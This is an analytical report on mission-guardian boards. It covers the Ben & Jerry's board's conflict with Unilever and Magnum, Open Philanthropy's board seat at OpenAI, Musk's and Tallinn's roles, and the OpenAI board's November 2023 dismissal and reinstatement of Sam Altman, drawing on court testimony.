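Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and the next year Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the whole company. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board it could not control. According to Fried and Reiter, the board had 11 seats, and Unilever filled two, including one with the chief executive. The other nine directors elected each other,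 and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the historical social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it decided where the company's charitable contributions went. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept all other powers. It appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors, and the chief executive managed the staff, budget and daily operations.

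Many decisions belonged on both lists. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, which was plainly an operational matter. According to a complaint the board later filed in court, the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and conflict with the mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. This is about the best result a safety-minded director could hope for, since the board changed an expensive decision without a lawsuit or a public dispute. The directors considered suing Unilever more than once in those years, but for two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

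### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories Israel occupied in 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law bars a company from refusing customers based on where they live. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

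The board did not even control the wording of this announcement. It had wanted no mention of staying in Israel, but the chief executive added a sentence saying the company would stay "through a different arrangement". The website's staff reported to him, so the board sent its own statement to NBC and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories permanently, under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. He therefore no longer needed a licence, which the directors had the power to block.

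The board sued on 5 July, after the transfer had closed, and failed to get an emergency order against it. In December the two sides settled. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, but could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, and a 2023 amendment set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Unilever then rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and censored four attempts to speak about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

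### How the owner replaced the board

David Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, left in March 2025. The board accused Unilever of ousting him for supporting the company's activism, while Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). In June Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. Greenfield resigned in protest in September.

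In spring 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) concluded that control of the board's membership was protecting the mission far better than the contract's other promises. That protection failed within months. In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as a separate listed company, Magnum. During the spin-off, Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. The agreement let only the independent directors remove one another, but Magnum got the same result by changing who was eligible to serve.

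The former directors challenged the new rules in court. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

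Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

In September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive conduct, of appointing friends to the board, and of directing about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Her lawyer called this a campaign of character assassination over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, and she has sued for defamation.

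According to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026), the litigation was still going on in December 2026. The foundation expected to close by the end of the year for lack of money, though Magnum disputed its account. Sales had grown by about 9% that year. The new chief executive, Jochanan Senf, said "the management team is running the business".

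### Can a mission board do too much?

Critics of mission-driven boards usually expect them to do too little because they will give way to founders, investors and employees with shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that a board may also do too much. They use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a mission.

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can pay managers according to profit, but nobody can measure a benefit to society well enough to reward guardians for producing it. Investors cannot dismiss guardians either, so nothing stops guardians from doing great harm to other people or pursuing the mission so badly that they set it back. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also defeat their own aims. Ben & Jerry's is their main example, because the directors tried to end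 sales in the occupied territories and Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell there. They read OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 as a second case.

They also argue that the directors stretched their mandate. The company's articles describe its mission as "progressive" but "nonpartisan", and the priorities listed in 2000 included sustainability, charity and farming methods. The directors could reply that the agreement allowed the mission to evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history. Still, the dispute shows how easily a broad mandate can grow. A board responsible for "safety" at an AI company could face the same accusation if it tried to block a military contract or a political advertising product.

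Fried disclosed that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers, but the disclosure does not name the side that hired him. The terms of the agreement come from corporate documents that others can check, but his judgement of who was at fault deserves more caution.

The evidence is also thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors had no agreed way to remove the guardians, and both companies had a public crisis. Anthropic's stockholders can end its Trust by a large supermajority. Even if only half of all such boards ever had a crisis, there would be a one-in-four chance that two chosen at random both had one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases cannot show that guardians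 will always fail.

The financial damage at Unilever is also uncertain. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion, around the time of the July 2021 announcement. But Unilever also released disappointing results that week, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and rising commodity prices were cutting into its margins. Fried and Reiter do not compare the fall with the share prices of rivals facing the same costs. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion, but over several months, which makes other causes even harder to rule out. The states that divested held almost $1 billion of Unilever's securities in total, less than 1% of the company's value. Fried and Reiter also count the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, among the consequences. The Reuters headline they cite for it mentions a failed deal with the drug company GSK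 and the arrival of an activist investor, but not Ben & Jerry's.

I think the two quiet decades are the best reason to doubt that the arrangement simply failed. Few of the investor protections described earlier in this report last that long, and the board apparently saved a factory during that time. But Fried argues, in his interview with Gioino, that a governance arrangement has to survive successors who are less agreeable than the first directors. The original independent directors came from the company's old board and knew what Unilever had agreed to. Mittal became chair in 2018, and Unilever had no say in the choice. This is a fair objection to any board that chooses its own successors, though a board whose members never changed their minds or fell out with the owner would not be much of a check.

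The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that nobody could remove these directors. Fried and Reiter considered the new term limits, but replied that their legality was in dispute and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. Castel's ruling came three months after their paper. If the eligibility rules survive, Unilever could have changed the board much earlier, and part of the cost to it came from its failure to use that power, or from its reluctance to face the publicity.

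The facts also support nearly the opposite diagnosis, that the directors had enough authority to start the fight but not to win it. If the board had controlled the Israeli business, Zinger's licence would have expired and the directors would have got much of what they wanted, at Unilever's expense. Investors would still have lost money, but the mission would not have suffered in the same way. Fried and Reiter come close to this diagnosis in a footnote, where they suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

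### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Trusts and foundations with charitable purposes have controlled some large companies for decades without a comparable crisis. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and funds a school with its income. The trustees choose their own successors, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did, and they appoint every Hershey director. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the shareholder-elected directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. The foundation's purposes include giving the company a stable basis for its business and supporting medical research and other scientific and humanitarian work.

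Fried and Reiter argue that these bodies get along with investors because their missions depend on profit. If Hershey earns less, the trust has less to spend on the school. A safety mission can require a company to give up its most profitable product, so they conclude that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors.

Hershey and Ben & Jerry's also differ in ownership. The Hershey trust owns the shares that give it control, while Unilever owned every share of Ben & Jerry's and the independent directors owned none. Hershey's stability could therefore be due partly to ownership as well as to the shared interest in profit. This is only partly encouraging for safety advocates, because ownership would make a mission board harder to bypass but would not remove the conflict over whether to release a dangerous and lucrative model.

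### Rights that the owner can work around

For most of its history, the Ben & Jerry's board would have passed three of the four tests in this report. The directors knew about the decisions they cared about, had nine of the 11 votes, and kept their seats until Magnum changed the eligibility rules. But they depended on others to carry out their decisions. Unilever signed the contract with Zinger, the chief executive controlled the website, and the foundation depended on money the owner could withhold. The staff's support did not help much. Employees walked out when Stever left, according to a Forbes report cited by van den Hoek, but he did not return.

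The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction if Unilever broke its terms, but Castel held that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf. A company whose chief executive answers to the owner is unlikely to sue that owner. A safety board therefore needs a contract that names the directors, or the body that elects them, as parties who can enforce it. It also needs a budget that management cannot cut off, to pay lawyers and outside evaluators during a dispute.

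The board should have to consent to any bylaw change that affects who may serve on it, and its powers should cover obvious substitutes for anything it can block. If a board can veto the release of an AI model but not the sale or licensing of the model's weights, the company could let a partner release the same model, much as Unilever gave Zinger the right to sell the same ice cream. The board would also need notice before such a deal closed, because a judge may be unwilling to undo it afterwards.

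## The seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 to 2021

Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 with much less in writing than the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had a contract that listed their powers. Open Philanthropy described the terms of the seat in one sentence on the page explaining its grant.

### The terms of the grant

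OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a board seat and $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Karnofsky would become a director and oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance with one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The published terms gave the two directors no veto or budget.

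Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings. He meant to argue for research on alignment (methods for making AI systems do what people intend), close study of the policy problems AI might cause, and good basic research. An adviser without a board vote could have done all of this.

When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI widely, and Open Philanthropy disagreed because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but it said new ones would not be surprising. Agreeing on what Karnofsky could do about a serious disagreement would have been easiest then, while relations were good.

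Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano. Both men were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. These ties were awkward because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the two laboratories most worth joining. But they were also useful, because a director who lives with two of the organisation's researchers has sources of information that its chief executive does not control, at least until those researchers leave.

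### From one director in four to one in nine

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* uses tax filings and archived web pages to reconstruct the board's membership each year. At the end of 2017 the board had six members, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI (2018) named the four who remained: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Karnofsky. All but Karnofsky were founders of OpenAI. If the board followed the usual majority rule, a motion needed three votes when all four attended, so Karnofsky and any one founder could block it.

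Karnofsky never had that much voting power again. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an OpenAI donor, joined the next month, and others soon followed. The board had eight members by March 2019 and nine by May 2021, when Karnofsky would have needed four allies to block a motion at a full meeting. But six of the nine did not work for OpenAI, so he had more potential allies than in 2018.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, with a cap on investors' returns. How Karnofsky voted is not public. The new structure gave the directors authority over a much larger business, but it also made Open Philanthropy's money far less important. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's annual payment. The three-year grant ended in about March 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board for roughly another 18 months, probably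 because the other directors were content to keep him.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, partly because of concerns about OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, resigned in autumn 2021 and cited a potential conflict of interest. He had remained a director for most of a year after his wife left to start a competitor. It is not known whether he recused himself from any discussions during that time, and the law would not necessarily have required him to. OpenAI did not announce his departure, and Loeber found only that his name disappeared from its website between October and November. According to Fortune (2025), he later joined Anthropic and worked on its policy for deciding what safeguards more capable models need.

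The Amodeis' departure thus deprived Karnofsky of an inside source at OpenAI and gave him a reason to leave the board. Open Philanthropy had disclosed his ties to them in 2017 but had not published a plan for the seat if those ties became a problem.

### How Helen Toner joined the board

Helen Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021, a few weeks before Karnofsky's name disappeared from the website. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat, based on the timing, her previous job at Open Philanthropy and Loeber's own impression that the seat was permanent.

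The timing and Toner's work history are documented, but the permanent seat is not. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant does not mention a right to name a successor, and neither does the shorter record published by Good Ventures, which funded much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Karnofsky later said that the grant had secured a seat "for a few years". A reader of Loeber's timeline objected that the deal had covered only three years, and that Karnofsky might therefore have nominated Toner but could not have forced the board to accept her. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, it mentioned Open Philanthropy only as a former employer. Open Philanthropy could have had further rights under a private agreement. But when Toner left the board in November 2023, nobody from Open Philanthropy replaced her, which would be odd if it still had a right to the seat.

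Most likely, Karnofsky recommended Toner and his fellow directors agreed. The board chose its own members, so a departing director could only recommend a successor. Altman welcomed Toner's "emphasis on safety" at the time, and two years later she voted to dismiss him. If the grant led to that vote at all, it did so through a director whom Open Philanthropy probably had no right to appoint.

Loeber also thought it inappropriate for two of the six directors to have such close ties to Open Philanthropy, because they would probably vote alike. In 2023 Toner and Tasha McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that he said got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Ties like these can put more sympathetic people on a board than a contract for one seat would, but they also give those directors' colleagues a reason to doubt their independence.

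### Evidence of influence

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly before deciding whether to renew it. One question it set itself was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. It does not seem to have published an answer, so most of the evidence comes from people who were involved or who knew people involved.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that much of its value came from taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world "highly debatable". But he did not name a decision he had changed in his answer.

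Someone who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky wrote on an online forum that it is hard to tell what difference any director makes. The same person said Karnofsky had raised safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. In a second-hand account that cannot be checked, another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them.

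OpenAI's safety research during those years also does not establish whether the board seat gave Karnofsky real oversight. Dario Amodei and Christiano were already working there when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so OpenAI would probably have done some of that research without Karnofsky on the board.

Critics argued that the grant mainly lent OpenAI credibility. Shortly after the announcement, one critic noted that $30 million was only about 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI was said to have. The critic reasoned that OpenAI could hardly have needed the money, so it must have wanted the endorsement of a prominent AI safety funder. By the critic's count, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI more than all its other AI safety grantees combined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked only on AI safety, had received $500,000 the year before.

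Open Philanthropy had hoped for nearly the opposite effect, expecting a close relationship with a leading laboratory to make safety research look more legitimate. Both effects may have occurred. Even a commenter who thought the grant had done a great deal of good named the implied endorsement as its main possible drawback, because it encouraged people worried about AI to work at OpenAI. The commenter guessed that these employees had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, though the grant was responsible for only some of them being there. The estimate is very rough, but a talented group of recruits could easily have mattered more than the $30 million.

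People also disagreed about whether the money itself sped OpenAI up. The commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky thought that without it OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner and created the for-profit company earlier. A sceptic replied that research depends partly on luck, and supposed that every $1 million buys a 1% chance of a breakthrough that attracts large investors. An extra $30 million would then raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73% for a laboratory that already had $100 million, but would make almost no difference to one that had $1 billion. The first commenter rejected the analogy because laboratories can raise money on much smaller achievements.

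If OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, the grant probably did little to speed up its work. But Open Philanthropy would then also have had little bargaining power, because threatening to withhold $10 million a year would not have stopped a project that OpenAI's leaders wanted.

### Elon Musk's donations and Shivon Zilis's seat

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, according to PBS, and was co-chair of its board from the start. When he left in February 2018, OpenAI said his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's AI work and that he would keep donating and advising. Altman described a fight over control when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. He said Musk had wanted total initial control of any for-profit company and had at one point suggested taking 90% of the equity, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's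 Altman over Elon Musk*.

Shivon Zilis, a friend of Musk's, advised OpenAI without pay and also worked for his companies. According to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Zilis testified that after Musk left the board she asked him whether to stay close to the founders "to keep information flowing" or to distance herself. He told her to stay close. Altman later invited her onto the board, where she served from 2020 to 2023.

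Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, and they agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her it was about to publish the story, though Brockman testified that he first learned of it from media reports. The board considered the matter and let her stay. She said that as a director she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk. One of OpenAI's lawyers said that she had passed information to Musk, but it is unclear whether the lawyer meant before or after she joined the board.

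Zilis was not a nominated director, since nobody has shown that Musk had any right to the seat. A director's personal ties are also evidently a poor guide to how they will vote. In 2023 Zilis voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk later described as the moment when the other founders "stole the charity".

Hoffman left in January 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Zilis left in March, around the time Musk started xAI, a competitor. At least three directors (Musk, Karnofsky and Hoffman) gave a conflict with other business or family interests as their reason for leaving, and Zilis probably had one too. A funder should expect to lose directors this way and agree in advance on how to replace them.

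Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. He sought roughly $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from the board. WMOT (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

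The ruling rested only on the statute of limitations, which was two or three years depending on the claim. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him. Musk said he would appeal.

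Musk might have struggled even if he had sued in time. His former chief of staff testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations, and Zilis knew of no promise to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers also produced documents showing Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary when it was created and considered investing in it. Friendly access to an organisation can therefore hurt a donor in court, because a donor who has heard about a change cannot easily claim years later to have just discovered it. A funder with a director on the board would find it even harder to claim ignorance.

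### Jaan Tallinn's role at Anthropic

OpenAI listed Jaan Tallinn among its new donors in February 2018. But Semafor reported in 2023 that he had offered to support OpenAI's safety research and ultimately contributed no money. He may have pledged money and not paid it, though neither account explains the difference. He does not appear among OpenAI's directors in any year Loeber covers.

Tallinn had a much stronger position at Anthropic, as the lead investor in its first major funding round, but he took no board seat. He instead proposed Luke Muehlhauser as "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about", and Muehlhauser joined the board. When Anthropic later announced a new director, the software executive Jay Kreps, Muehlhauser stepped down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Neither Anthropic's 2021 announcement of the round nor Tallinn's interview mentions an observer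 seat for Tallinn, but he could have had one, since private companies seldom publicise observers.

Tallinn has said his general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that criticism of this policy is fair but believes Anthropic's founders could have raised as much money without him. For years he could not easily sell his Anthropic shares, a serious drawback for someone who thinks dangerous AI may arrive soon. In November 2026, after Anthropic's public offering, Forbes estimated his fortune at more than $20 billion. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had no stake in OpenAI to vote or sell after Karnofsky left the board.

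## OpenAI's board against its chief executive, November 2023

By 2023 Open Philanthropy no longer had a seat on OpenAI's board, but two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, still had ties to AI safety organisations. On 17 November they and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days OpenAI had agreed in principle to take him back, and three of the four were to leave the board.

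Many of those involved later testified about these events in Elon Musk's lawsuit, either in court in spring 2026 or in recorded depositions. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that the old board had been careless. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has decided whose account of the dismissal is true.

### Six directors and three empty seats

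OpenAI's board had nine members in 2021 and six by autumn 2023. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left early in 2023, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. According to news reports at the time, the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president and board chair Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

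Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the three outside directors needed one insider's vote. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but he says in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only because several directors left for other reasons. If the board had filled two of the empty seats with allies of Altman, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

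The board's membership was already in dispute. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point told Altman he supported removing her. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

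The four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. The nonprofit's board controlled the company that made ChatGPT, and no stockholder could remove its members. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that on 16 November the four signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

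### What the directors said they were not told

The best-supported complaint is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a 2024 podcast quoted by Fortune (2024). She repeated this under oath. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reports that Toner was not surprised at the time because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and that she concluded Altman did not want to help it oversee the company. Zilis, who was still a director at the launch, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

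OpenAI disputes how much this mattered. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project and ran on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why managers did not think the launch needed the board's attention. But directors who learn about a product from social media have no chance to judge that for themselves before it launches.

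The complaints about safety reviews are harder to sort out. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group, reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need this review. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and sent the model for review anyway.

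On her account, Altman made a false statement but the model did not skip its review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said no board should accept the release of a model without a safety review, even if it turned out to be safe. He was assuming the facts as Musk's lawyer had described them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so her account weakens his evidence.

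Directors had other reasons to distrust what they heard about safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. A version of GPT-4 also reached users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the Deployment Safety Board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

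McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman, their chief executive. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

Altman denied deceiving anyone and blamed misunderstandings. KEYT quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so." Quartz (2026) reports that he also called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had given little justification. His general denials do not explain the ChatGPT launch or the GPT-4 approvals, but several of the accusations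 rest on one person's memory of a conversation.

### Evidence that came from executives

The outside directors did not work at OpenAI and, by Sutskever's account, visited the company about as often as the board met. They had noticed some problems themselves, but much of the detail came from Sutskever and Murati, who both reported to Altman. Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

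After Sutskever had several conversations with the outside directors, one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three outside directors, in an email designed to disappear, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew about them. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

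Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also the source of the memo's claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo review, or Brockman about a claim that Brockman had in effect been fired from an earlier job. When asked why, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. The memo suggested several people the directors could speak to, but Sutskever did not know of any director who had done so. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

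Checking the claims would have been risky, because the people who could confirm them worked for Altman and might have warned him. The *Kalisman* ruling described earlier suggests that the board could instead have openly appointed a special committee with its own lawyers and given it time to interview staff. Altman would have known about the committee, but he could not have claimed afterwards that nobody had investigated.

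The directors also needed someone inside the company to support their case in public. Murati had complained to Altman in writing in September 2022 about constant panic and shifting priorities. But she testified that her criticisms were "completely management related" and that she wanted him to remain chief executive. According to Field, Toner said Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realize that her own position could decide the outcome.

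### From the dismissal to the settlement

On Friday 17 November the board announced Altman's dismissal, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair. He resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed, according to Business Today (2023). Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal.

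By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return, and some directors had called him to ask whether he would discuss returning. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without him and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was defensible as a statement of nonprofit law, but disastrous to say to people whose jobs depended on the company.

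That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it, but news reports in 2023 said OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended because of them. The talks would have worried any employee who already suspected that directors with friends at a rival had removed Altman to benefit that rival.

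Murati, meanwhile, was trying to bring Altman back. The two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which indicate that she, as interim chief executive, had rehired him. When Altman asked her how the talks were going, she replied, "Directionally very bad." On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video streaming site Twitch. Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision.

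Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI group. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft began preparing a backup plan almost as soon as the board fired Altman. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop the two men from starting a company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

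Early on Monday 20 November, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board seemed close to resigning. That day, employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed, and testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

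On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and he officially returned on 29 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Taylor and Summers. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation. The departing directors could get these concessions because nobody could legally remove them, so a deal required their agreement.

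Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It had influenced the choice of directors before it had the seat. GeekWire reports that in the days after the dismissal Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in 2024. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice.

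### Why the staff signed

More than 700 of about 770 employees (over 90%) signed the letter, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, or at least wanted to appear so. Hundreds posted hearts or the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online. Their colleagues and possibly their future boss could see these posts, so the posts may overstate his support. Murati's name at the top of the letter shows that someone could distrust Altman's management and still want him back.

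Money probably mattered too. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, according to news reports that autumn. The dismissal put the deal in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. The evidence for this motive is mainly the timing. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his own equity, but he had voted for the dismissal, so his testimony is weak evidence of how an engineer expecting a first large payout felt. Microsoft also publicly promised to match employees' pay, so those who signed the threat to leave risked less money.

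The board's weak explanation for the dismissal is easier to document. The letter criticized how the board had carried out the dismissal and complained that it had given no written evidence for its allegations. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* reports that Nadella told the court he never got "a specific answer" when he asked why Altman was fired. Murati testified that she had pressed for a fuller justification, but she also texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". At least one signatory had therefore heard the board's case and was not persuaded, so a better public statement might not have been enough.

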